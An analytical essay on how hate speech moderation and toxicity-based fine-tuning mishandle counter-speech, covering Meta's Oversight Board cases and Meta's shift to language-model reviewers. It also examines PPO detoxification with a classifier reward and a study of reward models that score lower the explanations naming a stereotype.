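Meta's hate speech policy banned expressions of contempt for a protected group, including statements of hatred and admissions of intolerance. Meta argued that calling oneself a man-hater was such a statement, even if one added that one doesn't hate all men. Meta's *Second Bundled Case About Violence Against Women* (2023) describes the woman as acknowledging a "generalized hatred of men". Meta also saw an implied comparison between men and snakes, which it thought arguably broke the rules, but it said it removed the post only for the expression of hate.

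A majority of the Board read the video as a whole and disagreed. The woman's explanation of "man-hater" is about condemning violence. The majority thought the snake comparison strengthened her case, because it depends on most snakes being harmless. It conceded that this post was harder to assess than the first and that judging it correctly required a careful analysis of all its language.

Some members thought the video did express contempt for men, but they disagreed about whether it should be removed. One group wanted it to stay down and warned of unintended consequences for both men and women. Others believed it broke Meta's rules but would have left it up because they saw no likely and imminent harm.

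Meta's position has some merit. If a disclaimer could cancel an expression of hatred, people would use it against other groups. "I'm a Muslim-hater, but I don't hate all Muslims" would be alarming to read under a mosque's announcement. The majority could answer that this post would still be hateful as a whole, because its writer has not redefined the term or condemned violence. But reviewers would have to read or watch the whole post to make that judgment, and the Board notes that they often have only seconds.

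The dispute stems from a choice Meta made years earlier to protect men and women equally under its hate speech rule. Phrases such as "men are trash" violate that rule, and women had been protesting their removal from Facebook since at least 2017. In 2019, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that a policy recognising differences in power between groups would be hard to enforce. Meta later discussed changing its approach to gender-based hate speech but decided to keep it. A more accurate classifier would only apply the existing rule more consistently, without settling whether such phrases should be violations.

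The video would therefore be a poor test of a classifier. The HateCheck team discarded sentences that annotators could not agree on, and it would probably have discarded this case too. The wampum belt post is a much better test, because Meta and the Board both accept that the artist was condemning hate.

### What Meta measured after the wampum belt

In its wampum belt decision, the Board asked Meta to measure how accurately it handled speech allowed by the exceptions to its hate speech policy, including condemnation and awareness-raising. Meta regularly assessed its enforcement of the policy as a whole, but the Board observed that a system that does well on average can still do badly on a small category of posts.

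In a January 2022 reply included in its record of the case, Meta (2023) said it had no ready sample of permitted posts condemning abuse to test. Reviewers marked posts only as violating or not violating, and neither they nor the automated systems recorded which exception applied. Asking reviewers for a reason would take time and reduce the number of posts they could check. Meta would have had to gather examples by hand and get its experts to agree on the correct label for each. It said it was studying whether this was feasible.

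In August 2022, Meta reported on the experiment it ran instead (Meta, 2022). Reviewers at five sites gave 3,000 responses to 20 samples of hate speech content, all for one of Meta's busiest markets. Accuracy varied between sites by no more than about five percentage points either way, and Meta found no statistically significant difference. This partly answered the Board's question about whether a reviewer's location matters. However, if each sample was a single post, the result rests on only 20 posts.

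The experiment did not test the exceptions. Meta said it had examined hate speech enforcement in general because its reviewers don't record why a post is acceptable. It added that its precision for hate speech was "consistently very high", but gave the figure only to the Board, in confidence. Precision normally means the share of removed posts that broke the rules, so wrongly removed denunciations barely affect it if they are rare.

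Meta then declared the recommendation complete. In its decision on the answer to Ye, the Board later wrote that Meta had "demonstrated implementation" of it. Perhaps the confidential data satisfied the Board, but what Meta made public doesn't match what the Board asked for.

Meta also tested whether users' explanations could help reviewers. In 2018, it let people write freely about why they disagreed with a removal, but only 2 per cent of what they wrote supported reversing it. Many expressed anger or objected to the rules. In December 2020, it offered a menu of reasons, including that Facebook had misunderstood the context or intent of the post. Meta said that this could affect decisions, but gave no figures. A menu seems promising for counter-speech, since the artist or the Swedish campaigner could have chosen that option in seconds, but it would help only if the reviewer saw the answer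 and was free to act on it.

### Slurs in 2026

Meta has since renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct", and the Oversight Board is still finding similar mistakes. In June 2026, the Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covered five posts from Greece, Germany, Ecuador, the United States and India. Meta had removed all five, then restored them after the Board brought them to its attention. Meta acknowledges in its own *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) that each removal was an error.

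In four of the posts, people used a slur about themselves, as a greeting or in a friendly rap battle. These posts use reclaimed or affectionate language, not counter-speech. The Indian post is closer to the other cases here. It told the story of Udaiya Chamar, a nineteenth-century revolutionary who fought British rule. People have used the caste name "Chamar" to insult Dalits, though many Dalits now use it with pride. The video used the word as part of his name, which it could hardly have left out.

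The summary decision doesn't establish whether software or people removed the posts. According to the decision, the Board asked Meta in 2024 to publish its internal checks on the accuracy of human and automated enforcement of the policy, in a form that would allow comparisons between languages. Meta replied that it had launched a first version of a new measurement system and would share results as the system matured. Meta had shared no results by June 2026. The Board counted 73 recommendations still in progress, some since 2023.

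Meta now lets users add context when they appeal, although it has not told the Board which countries and languages this covers. It was still considering whether to prioritize appeals that invoke an exception.

### Language models as reviewers

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules. San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI* lists results that Meta gave, including that the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. The other examples concerned scams, impersonation and stolen accounts, and none of the examples involved hate speech.

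Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, cites a *Financial Times* report that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June. Meta aimed to automate at least 90 per cent in some categories by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises the same report, dates the first half of this change to 2025. If that is right, language models may have reviewed some of the five posts with slurs, which date from April to November of that year.

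Meta told the *Financial Times* that its language models make 13 per cent fewer errors than human reviewers and find 10 per cent more violations. These figures come from internal tests, and Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that the published accounts don't explain how Meta ran them, what it counted as an error or which languages it included.

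Even if the figures are correct, the treatment of counter-speech could have got worse. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes on a set of posts, including 20 removals of counter-speech. A model that makes 870 mistakes on the same posts has made 13 per cent fewer, even if 60 of them are removals of counter-speech. But a language model could equally do better on these posts, because it can read a whole caption in the few seconds that a reviewer has and doesn't get tired.

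If Meta's instructions to the model repeat the old guidance to remove a statement whenever its meaning is unclear, the model could remove the Swedish caption even if it understands every word. According to The Decoder, Meta trained its moderation models on past decisions by human reviewers, and heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* adds that these included decisions on appeals. Reviewers made seven such decisions on the first Swedish post, one of them on appeal, and all were for removal. Unless Meta corrects records like this before training, the model will learn the reviewers' mistakes.

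On 25 November, *The Guardian* reported similar concerns from several Meta employees, who spoke anonymously. They warned that automated systems misread context, especially outside English, and remove legitimate posts. According to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), they also said that layoffs had cut some moderation groups by half or two thirds, and that users had little chance of reaching anyone who could reverse a mistake. Meta replied with the figures of 13 and 10 per cent, and said that users can appeal.

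The employees know the systems from inside but give no measurements to support their warnings. Outside figures are hard to interpret. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 657 incidents in the first half of 2026. Infobae attributes 514 of them to Meta's platforms, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* attributes all 657. The group recorded 210 on Meta in all of 2025. Some of the increase may come from more people reporting incidents, and a recorded incident isn't necessarily an error or the work of AI. The group could document a reply in 98 of the 296 cases where someone had reported an appeal.

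Meta does not appear to have published separate figures for counter-speech or victim testimony, either for its human reviewers or for the models replacing them. In 2022 it said that reviewers had no time to note which exception protected a post. That obstacle should now be smaller, because a language model can record the exception with little extra work. Meta's experts could then check samples of the posts that the model allowed as condemnation and of those it removed, and calculate the error rate that the Board first asked for in the wampum belt case.

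## A hate speech classifier as the reward in fine-tuning

Meta's moderation systems act on posts that people have already written. A classifier can also affect what a language model writes, if developers use its score as the reward in fine-tuning. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and publishes software for training them, explains a widely taught recipe for this in *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, which means training on rewards. In this recipe, the reward comes from a hate speech classifier that Meta researchers helped to build. The education company DeepLearning.AI teaches a version of the recipe in a course lab.

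### The training loop

In each round, the model continues a prompt and the classifier scores the result. Hugging Face used the opening words of sentences from web pages as prompts, and kept only those with a toxicity score above 0.3 to make toxic continuations more likely.

The classifier produces two numbers, one for "hate" and one for "not hate", and a standard formula converts them into probabilities. Hugging Face tried several rewards based on these outputs and found that training ran most smoothly with the unconverted "not hate" number. This number has no fixed upper limit, so it can keep rising even when the probability of "not hate" is already close to 100 per cent.

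The course lab uses the same reward. Fernando (2023), in *Fine-Tuning FLAN-T5 with Reinforcement Learning (PPO) and PEFT to Generate Less-Toxic Summaries*, works through the lab and shows its outputs. In the lab, FLAN-T5, a small language model from Google, summarises everyday conversations. To demonstrate the reward, the lab scores two sentences that could come from such a summary. When Person 1 tells Tommy that he didn't like a movie, the reward is 3.11 and the probability of hate is 0.4 per cent. When Person 1 tells Tommy that the movie was "terrible, dumb and stupid", the reward drops to −0.69 and the probability of hate rises to 74 per cent.

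The lab presents the second sentence as an example of toxic text. But a film isn't a protected group, and the sentence only reports what somebody said about it. This is a false positive on reported speech, and the reward would push a model to omit such remarks from its summaries, even when they were the point of the conversation.

After the scoring, PPO adjusts the model's parameters to make replies with higher rewards than expected more likely and those with lower rewards less likely. With this reward alone, a model might learn to answer every prompt with the same pleasant sentence. The program therefore keeps a frozen copy of the original model and compares the probabilities the two models give each reply. It subtracts more from the reward the further the model in training drifts from the copy.

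Hugging Face tested three models before and after training, using 400 toxic prompts. Mean toxicity fell from 0.188 to 0.092 for a model with 2.7 billion parameters, and from 0.163 to 0.115 for one with 125 million. For the largest, with 6 billion, it fell only from 0.170 to 0.151, which could be due to chance. Fernando's run of ten updates, with 16 summaries each, was too short to show much. Average toxicity on 11 conversations rose from 0.030 to 0.043.

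In the lab, the same classifier supplies the reward and measures toxicity afterwards, so if the fine-tuned model produced less of the harmless text that the classifier mistakes for hate, that would count as an improvement.

### What the training aims for

For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model writes the reply y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

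$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The number β sets the weight of this penalty. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Faal and Schmitt, 2022) uses a penalty of this form.

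The best possible result of the training is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Each reply's new probability is its original probability times exp(r/β), divided by Z so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. β log Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so the objective is largest there.

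Suppose a nurse asks a model to draft a harassment complaint, and the original model is equally likely to write "On 3 March my supervisor said to me, 'People like you are too stupid to be nurses'" or "On 3 March my supervisor made an inappropriate remark to me." The version with the quote is more useful, because an employer can hardly investigate a remark without knowing what it was. Suppose also that the classifier, because of the insult, gives that version a reward of −1 and the vague version a reward of 3. These rewards are invented, but the gap of 4 is close to the 3.8 between the lab's two sentences about the film.

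At β = 2, the quoting version's weight is 0.5 × e^(−0.5), or 0.30, and the vague version's is 0.5 × e^(1.5), or 2.24. Dividing each by their sum gives these probabilities, shown alongside those for β = 1:

| | Reward | Before training | After, β = 2 | After, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the insult | −1 | 50% | 11.9% | 1.8% |
| Vague | 3 | 50% | 88.1% | 98.2% |

Only the gap between the rewards matters. Adding 10 to both would change nothing.

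The nurse could ask for the exact words. Suppose the original model would then quote them 99 per cent of the time. With the same rewards, the trained model would quote them 93 per cent of the time at β = 2 and 64 per cent at β = 1. Clear instructions therefore partly protect quotation, but only for users who know that they need the exact words.

The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards. Nicholas Kluge Corrêa built another toxicity classifier for use as a reward, and its *ToxicityModel* page on Hugging Face shows its scores for two replies to someone who wants insults to use against a brother. A polite refusal gets 9.6 and a list of insults gets −7.3. With a gap of almost 17, training at β = 2 would multiply the odds of the refusal relative to the list by about 4,700. Faal and Schmitt started with β at 0.1, then had the program raise or lower it by up to 1 per cent per update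 to keep the drift near a target.

The formula describes the end point of perfect training, which real runs may never come near. Real models can also produce countless versions, and training might favour one that keeps the quotation but scores better, perhaps because it adds that the remark was unacceptable. The example shows which way training pushes a model and how quickly that pressure grows as β falls, but it can't predict how often an actual model would quote.

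### Scores below the threshold

A moderation system treats all posts below its threshold alike. If the threshold is 0.5, a denunciation of hate that scores 0.3 stays up, and so does a cake recipe that scores 0.01. When the score is used as a reward, there is no threshold, so the denunciation gets a lower reward than the recipe.

Fernando's outputs include two summaries of a conversation about hats, with rewards of 0.77 and 1.30. Neither is hateful, though the lower-scoring one contains a garbled remark about a pig. At β = 1, the difference in reward would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring summary over the other by 1.7.

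When updating the model, Faal and Schmitt's method compares each reply's reward with the reward for the model's default reply, which the model produces by always choosing the most likely next word. A reply that scores lower than the default becomes less likely, even if the classifier rates it as almost certainly harmless.

Training can also affect texts that the classifier never scored. When a platform wrongly removes a post, other posts are unchanged, but a training update changes parameters that the model uses for all its writing. Low rewards for quoted insults in complaints could therefore also make the model quote less when it summarises a trial or explains a news story. How far this habit would spread depends on the model and the training prompts, and can't be calculated from the formula.

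The error is also harder to notice than a removed post. The artist whose wampum belt post Meta removed knew it was gone and could appeal, but a nurse who receives a vague draft doesn't see what the model would have written before fine-tuning.

### How this classifier did on HateCheck

The size of the problem depends on the classifier's errors, and the classifier in this recipe did very well on HateCheck. According to its model page, *LFTW R4 Target*, it comes from *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020). Vidgen also worked on HateCheck.

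Vidgen and colleagues had 20 trained annotators write texts that would fool a classifier, retrained the classifier on those texts, and asked the annotators to fool the new version. They did this over four rounds and collected 41,255 texts. From the second round on, half of the texts were versions of others, changed just enough to reverse the correct label. Annotators could do this by, for instance, negating an attack or quoting hate and commenting on it. In the second round, the team also gave them a list of things that tend to confuse classifiers, including counter-speech by members of the group under attack and by other people.

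The classifier in the recipe was trained on data from the first three rounds and 11 older datasets. The team gave the second round's texts a hundred times their normal weight, so examples of counter-speech appeared repeatedly in its training.

The classifier correctly labelled 95 per cent of HateCheck's hateful sentences and 93 per cent of the harmless ones, compared with 90 and 48 per cent for Perspective. Vidgen and colleagues don't give separate results for counter-speech, but the classifier mislabelled only about 82 of the 1,165 harmless sentences. Even if all of these errors were among the 314 sentences that denounce hate by quoting it or referring to it, the classifier would have labelled about three quarters of that group correctly, compared with 17 per cent for Perspective.

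This is a good reason to worry less about this method than about one that uses Perspective's 2020 scores as the reward. It also supports the idea that classifiers misclassify counter-speech partly because they see too little of it in training.

But the result may make the classifier look better than it is. The annotators' list covered many of the same weaknesses as HateCheck, and 21 of their texts match HateCheck sentences, ignoring capitals and punctuation. In the fourth round, the classifier still misclassified 27.7 per cent of the annotators' texts, though they had designed these to be hard. It also classified the lab's sentence about a stupid film as hateful, even though the list included harmless complaints about objects, such as a rubbish cup.

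More importantly, HateCheck measures only which side of a threshold a sentence falls on. A denunciation with a 40 per cent probability of hate counts as correct, but it would earn a much lower reward than a bland sentence at 0.4 per cent. The classifier is openly available, so researchers could measure this effect by pairing each of HateCheck's denunciations with a version that leaves out the hateful words and comparing the two rewards. The same test on complaints like the nurse's would cover testimony, which HateCheck lacks.

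### Side effects of other detoxification methods

Two studies from 2021 measured what language models lost when developers used toxicity labels or classifiers to make them less toxic. Those measurements are still useful, although neither study used rewards and both tested models that are now very old.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested three methods on a model with 1.4 billion parameters:

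| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Remove web pages with high Perspective scores, then train a model on the rest |
| Output filtering | Generate up to four continuations and keep one that a classifier scores as harmless |
| Steering | Use a classifier to nudge the model's internal state away from toxicity as it writes |

The strictest data filter removed every page with a Perspective score above 0.05, leaving 22 per cent of the pages. Welbl and colleagues note that moderation systems should use thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9. Like a reward, this filter acted on differences between texts that almost any moderator would leave up.

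The team then measured how well the models trained on filtered data predicted existing texts. Filtering made prediction worse for every group of texts, but especially for texts about or by marginalised groups. The original model had predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models predicted the sentences about women less well than those about men. Prediction also worsened more for sentences about Hispanic Americans than for those about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in White-aligned English. Perspective gave 27.9 per cent of the African-American English tweets a toxicity score above 0.5, compared with 15.4 per cent of the White-aligned tweets.

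Human raters agreed that the detoxified models were less toxic on average. But after the strongest interventions, most of the continuations that Perspective still scored as very toxic were false positives. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2 per cent of the continuations that Perspective flagged from the most heavily filtered model, compared with 4.1 per cent for the original model. One of the researchers read 50 flagged continuations that mentioned identity terms and judged about a third harmless, a third toxic and a third unclear.

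Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar effects in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They tested output filtering, two steering methods and further training on non-toxic comments. They mainly measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. On harmless tweets, one steering method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 for those in White-aligned English and 4.3 for those that mentioned minority identities. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. With the other steering method, GeDi, the ratio reached almost 400 at the strongest setting.

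Some of the damage came from detoxifying the models with online comments and testing them on tweets, but that can't easily explain why the damage was so uneven. Xu and colleagues blame the labels, because annotators often misjudge African-American English as toxic and many toxic comments attack minorities. Both the dialect and the names of minority groups therefore become associated with toxicity. They argue that any method that relies on such labels is likely to have the same effect. That would include using a classifier trained on them as a reward, which their experiments didn't test.

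Measurements of this kind could miss the removal of quoted abuse. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) by at most −ln(ε)/n, where n is the length of the text in tokens (words or parts of words). A filter could therefore reject 99 per cent of 100-token texts that quote abuse and add less than 0.05 to the loss on them.

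The nurse's complaint gives a similar result. When the probability of the quoting version falls from 50 to 1.8 per cent, its total loss rises by 3.3. If the complaint is 50 tokens long, the rise is 0.07 per token, less than half of what the strictest data filter added on the least toxic web pages. Counting how often a model quotes would show the change much more clearly.

### Rewards corrected for identity bias

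Faal and Schmitt used a reward designed to avoid the bias against minority identities. They trained their reward model on comments that Jigsaw had published with labels for toxicity and for the groups mentioned. The model had to predict whether a comment was toxic, the type of toxicity, and any gender, religion, race or sexual orientation mentioned. These six tasks shared most of the model's parameters. They hoped that learning to recognise identities as a separate task would make the model rely on them less when judging toxicity.

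They then used PPO to fine-tune a small version of GPT-2. For each prompt, the model wrote 20 continuations. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which Perspective gave at least one continuation a toxicity score of 0.5 or more.

| Prompts | Original GPT-2 | Further training on non-toxic text | Faal and Schmitt's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 70.0 | 45.4 | 4.0 |
| Harmless | 23.4 | 13.9 | 0.5 |
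| About women | 52.5 | 29.8 | 2.2 |
| About men | 43.4 | 24.4 | 2.0 |
| About African Americans | 44.7 | 24.8 | 1.8 |
| About European Americans | 37.4 | 20.8 | 1.8 |
| About religions | 45.3 | 30.4 | 2.0 |

The reward almost eliminated high toxicity scores, and the differences between groups nearly disappeared. But Faal and Schmitt didn't compare their reward model with an ordinary one trained only to detect toxicity, so reinforcement learning may have produced most of the improvement, with or without the identity tasks.

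The scores also don't measure whether the model still wrote about these groups in any depth. A model that followed every prompt about African Americans with something bland would score very well. Faal and Schmitt checked the perplexity of the continuations, which stayed about the same or fell for most groups but rose from 71 to 95 for religions. High perplexity can reveal garbled text, but bland text is easy to predict, so its perplexity would be low.

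Correcting for identity also doesn't deal with quotation, because none of the six tasks involves identifying whose words a comment contains. Faal and Schmitt also left out comments that some annotators, but fewer than half, had called toxic, which removed about 396,000 of the 1.8 million. Annotators disagree about quoted abuse, so many examples of it may have been removed. A possible remedy is a seventh task, in which the model predicts whether the writer is quoting or reporting someone else. The annotation form for *Ex Machina* collected a similar label in 2016.

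Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser, in *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2024), tried to reduce false positives by combining classifiers. To compute the reward for a chatbot's reply, Perspective and ToxiGen HateBERT first score the reply on its own. If the combined result is not toxic, another classifier scores the reply together with the conversation. According to the abstract, toxicity fell from 24 to 5 per cent.

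The order of these steps is a problem for counter-speech. The conversation could show that a wrongly flagged reply repeats an insult to reject it, but the reward uses the conversation only for replies that have already passed, so context can add a flag but never remove one. In the study by Gligorić and colleagues, both of the classifiers that do the initial scoring made this kind of mistake.

### Testing what a model stops writing

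None of these studies measured how often a model wrote counter-speech, testimony or quoted abuse before and after training with a toxicity reward. The claim that such training makes models quote less is an inference from the classifiers' errors, the training objective and the side effects of other methods. Hugging Face acknowledges that toxicity classifiers are biased and recommends comparing detoxified models for fairness and diversity before using them, but it reports results only for toxicity.

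The effect could be small. The classifier in the recipe probably classifies most plain denunciations correctly, the KL penalty limits how far a model can move from its starting point, and short training on web sentences may have little influence on how it drafts a complaint. But the lab's sentence about the film shows that a reported insult can lower a summary's reward by almost four points.

Researchers could run an experiment using the lab's own task. They could write conversations in which one person insults another, so that an accurate summary has to include the insult. They could also add requests for harassment complaints and for replies to hateful posts. They would train two copies of a model, one with the classifier's reward and one with a reward corrected by hand for quotation and testimony, and count how often each repeats the relevant words. Comparing the two would show whether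 any omissions came from the classifier's mistakes or from the training in general.

People would need to judge the results, following clear instructions. Welbl and colleagues found that their raters were unsure whether to call a text toxic if it quoted toxic words, even if it quoted them to disagree. If raters settled this in different ways, their inconsistent ratings could hide a real change.

If quotation declined, developers could change the reward. A learner's post on DeepLearning.AI's forum, *Lab 3, 2.2 Reward Model*, asks how to make the reward cover more than toxicity. One answer is to add a score for how fully a reply conveys what happened. If the nurse's quoting draft earned four extra points for this, it would tie with the vague one, and each would keep its original 50 per cent. A reward model trained on human preferences could supply such a score, provided it didn't also penalise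 quoted abuse.

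## Preference reward models that mark down explanations of hate

Researchers tested how two reward models trained on human preferences score explanations of why a joke is racist. Both usually gave the higher score to the answer that left out the stereotype behind the joke. A helpful answer has to name that stereotype, and people comparing two answers should choose the one that does, so a reward model trained on their preferences should, in principle, treat quoted abuse better than a hate speech classifier does.

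### Learning from pairs of answers

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe the usual training method. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, and crowdworkers pick the better answer in each pair. The guidelines they follow often combine several aims, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The developers then train a language model to give each answer a single number, the reward r, so that the gap between two rewards predicts which answer people chose. The prediction uses the Bradley–Terry formula:

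$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If response A has a reward of 2 and response B a reward of 1, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73 per cent. Training adjusts the model to maximise the probability it assigns to the choices people made.

A reward model can learn to penalise offensive words even if nobody labels anything as toxic. Suppose that in many training pairs only one answer contains a slur, and that people rejected that answer 90 per cent of the time, usually because it was abusive. If the model scored answers only on whether they contained a slur, it would fit these choices best by subtracting 2.2 points for a slur, since 1/(1 + e^(−2.2)) is 0.9. Even if an explanation that quotes the slur to condemn it deserves one point more than a vague alternative without the slur, this penalty leaves it 1.2 points behind, and the model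 predicts that 77 per cent of people would prefer the vague answer.

A real reward model reads the whole answer and could learn to distinguish a condemnation from an insult. To learn this, it would need training pairs in which the better answer contains the offensive words, and these are probably rare, just as denunciations are rare in toxicity datasets. The standard tests of reward models may not expose the problem. *HARM* (Vecchi, Britto et al., 2026) points out that the safety questions in RewardBench, the best-known benchmark, mostly check whether a model scores refusals above harmful answers. RewardBench's successor leaves out debatable categories.

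### Three explanations of the same post

Vecchi and colleagues started with 30,899 posts from an existing collection in which annotators had marked whether each post was offensive and, if so, written down the stereotype it implied. Four language models (Qwen3-14B, Phi-4, Falcon-3-10B and Gemma-3-27B) each explained every post at three levels of context, for a total of 370,788 explanations. At the first level, the models saw only the post. At the second, they were also told whether it was offensive. At the third, they were also given the targeted group and the stereotype.

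One post is a joke in which Harvard rejects the narrator, who then works in a coal mine, forgets to shower, visits Harvard again and gets in. The table summarises Falcon's three explanations and the rewards they got from ArmoRM, a widely used open reward model.

| Level | What the explanation says | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The joke isn't inherently offensive, though it may seem to belittle people who struggle academically | 0.125 |
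| 2 | It is offensive because it mocks Harvard's admissions process and the value of hygiene | 0.097 |
| 3 | It suggests that Black people get into Harvard without merit, and it likens their skin to coal | 0.004 |

Only the third explanation gets the joke, and it has by far the lowest reward.

The next table gives the percentage of posts for which each scorer ranked the better-informed explanation first. URM is another open reward model. The judges are the four language models that wrote the explanations and also scored them from 1 to 5. The first row shows how often people preferred the better-informed explanation in a smaller check.

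| | Harmless posts: level 3 above level 1 | Offensive posts: level 3 above level 1 | Offensive posts: level 3 above level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 63 | 60 | 59 |
| ArmoRM | 64 | 34 | 28 |
| URM | 65 | 25 | 23 |
| Language models as judges (average) | 24 | 13 | 11 |

On harmless posts, which had no stereotype to name, the two reward models ranked the third level first about as often as people did. On offensive posts, they usually ranked it last. ArmoRM's scores fell when the explanation went beyond calling the post offensive and named the stereotype. Calling the post offensive doesn't seem to have been the problem, because ArmoRM ranked the second level above the first for 55 per cent of offensive posts.

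The judges' figures look worse, but they are weaker evidence of an aversion to stereotypes. A judge could give only five scores, so two explanations often got the same one, and Vecchi and colleagues counted every tie as an error. A judge that gave every explanation a 4 would have scored zero per cent without any such aversion. The 11 per cent therefore shows that these judges were poor at telling the explanations apart, but it can't show that they preferred the vaguer ones.

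### Other reasons for the low scores

Vecchi and colleagues also ran a sentiment classifier over the explanations. At the third level, rewards fell as sentiment became more negative, with correlations of −0.40 for ArmoRM and −0.43 for URM, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Differences in sentiment account for less than a fifth of the variation in rewards. The explanations also covered different posts. An explanation of why a joke is harmless will be more cheerful than an explanation of a racist one, and it may also be easier to write well.

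In a more direct test, the researchers kept the posts the same but rewrote some third-level explanations by hand to remove references to stereotypes. ArmoRM's rewards rose by 37 per cent on average. One explanation originally described a joke about an Ethiopian athlete as portraying Ethiopians as thin and starving. The researchers changed it to say only that the joke relies on "stereotypes about nationality and physical appearance", which doesn't tell a puzzled reader what the stereotype is. Its reward rose from 0.078 to 0.122.

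The percentage increase in reward isn't very informative, because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. The reward for one of the four published examples rose by 1,762 per cent because it had started close to zero. In absolute terms, all four rewards rose by between 0.02 and 0.04. Some of the increase may be a reward for hedging, because the rewriting also softened the claims. For example, it changed "is considered offensive" to "may be interpreted as offensive".

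Length probably isn't the main cause. Reward models tend to favour longer answers, and three of the four language models wrote less at the third level than at the second. But Gemma wrote more, averaging 136 words compared with 123, and ArmoRM was least accurate at ranking Gemma's explanations of offensive posts.

The reward models may simply have failed to understand the jokes, and this is harder to rule out. ArmoRM and URM were given the post and the explanation, but not the stereotype that the annotators had written down. To a reader who doesn't connect coal dust with skin colour, the third explanation of the Harvard joke looks like a wild accusation, and a low score for it would be reasonable. Repeating the comparison with openly racist posts, whose meaning is obvious, would help to distinguish a failure to understand the jokes from a tendency to mark down explanations of hate.

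ArmoRM learned from more than preferences. It combines scores for 19 attributes, one of which comes from a dataset of answers labelled safe or unsafe. Those labels may be responsible for part of the penalty.

### Whether people prefer the third level

The study treats the third level as the correct choice for offensive posts, but people often disagreed. Vecchi and colleagues had three crowdworkers rank the three explanations for each of 200 posts. The researchers discarded 257 of the 600 responses for signs of carelessness, which left 343 from 26 people. For offensive posts, these people preferred the third level to the second 59 per cent of the time. They put all three in the expected order only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for random ranking.

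Even the 59 per cent may be an overestimate, because the instructions came close to describing the third level. They defined a faithful explanation as one that accurately points out the offensive content, such as a stereotype, and explains why it is offensive.

In some cases the third level is plainly worse. In one post, a Hmong American describes asking for Pixar stamps at a post office. The clerk brings out Chinese New Year stamps instead, pushes them forward when the customer declines, and says thank you in Chinese. The collection labels this post offensive, and according to the third-level explanation, it perpetuates stereotypes about Asian people. But the customer was reporting the clerk's stereotyping. ArmoRM rightly gave the higher reward to the sanitised version, which describes the post as "a personal encounter". The mistake came from labels that treated testimony as an offence,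 and a language model then wrote a fluent justification for them.

A scorer that exactly shared these crowdworkers' preferences would therefore rank the third level above the second for only 59 per cent of offensive posts. ArmoRM did so for 28 per cent. If both figures held for the same set of posts, people would have preferred the explanation that named the stereotype, and ArmoRM the other, for at least 31 per cent of them (59 minus 28). For URM, the minimum is 36 per cent. These estimates are rough because the human check was small, but the gap is too wide for a few careless workers to explain.

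The evidence still supports the claim that two reward models rank explanations that name a stereotype last considerably more often than people do, though this claim is narrower than the headline figures suggest. It matters less that machines wrote the explanations, because a reward model also scores text written by a language model during fine-tuning, whereas a moderation classifier has to deal with human writing.

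### Reweighting the attributes

Vecchi and colleagues then built a replacement, the Hate-Aware Reward Model (HARM). It leaves ArmoRM unchanged but learns a new way to combine its 19 attribute scores, which cover qualities such as coherence, complexity, truthfulness and safety. Two formulas each turn the 19 scores into a reward, one intended for offensive posts and the other for harmless ones. A third uses the same scores to set the weight of each reward. Together, the three formulas have only 841 adjustable parameters, which the team trained with the Bradley–Terry model on pairs of explanations from different levels.

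HARM ranked the third level above the second for 79 per cent of offensive posts, compared with 28 per cent for ArmoRM. In a separate test, a much simpler version with a single weight for each attribute reached 73 per cent. ArmoRM's attribute scores must therefore already contain most of the information needed to recognise a third-level explanation, but the usual way of combining them tends to rank it below the second level.

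However, HARM may recognise third-level explanations without recognising good ones, because it may partly have learned to reward complicated prose. Third-level explanations are harder to read than the others by most standard measures, and HARM gives heavy weight to the complexity attributes.

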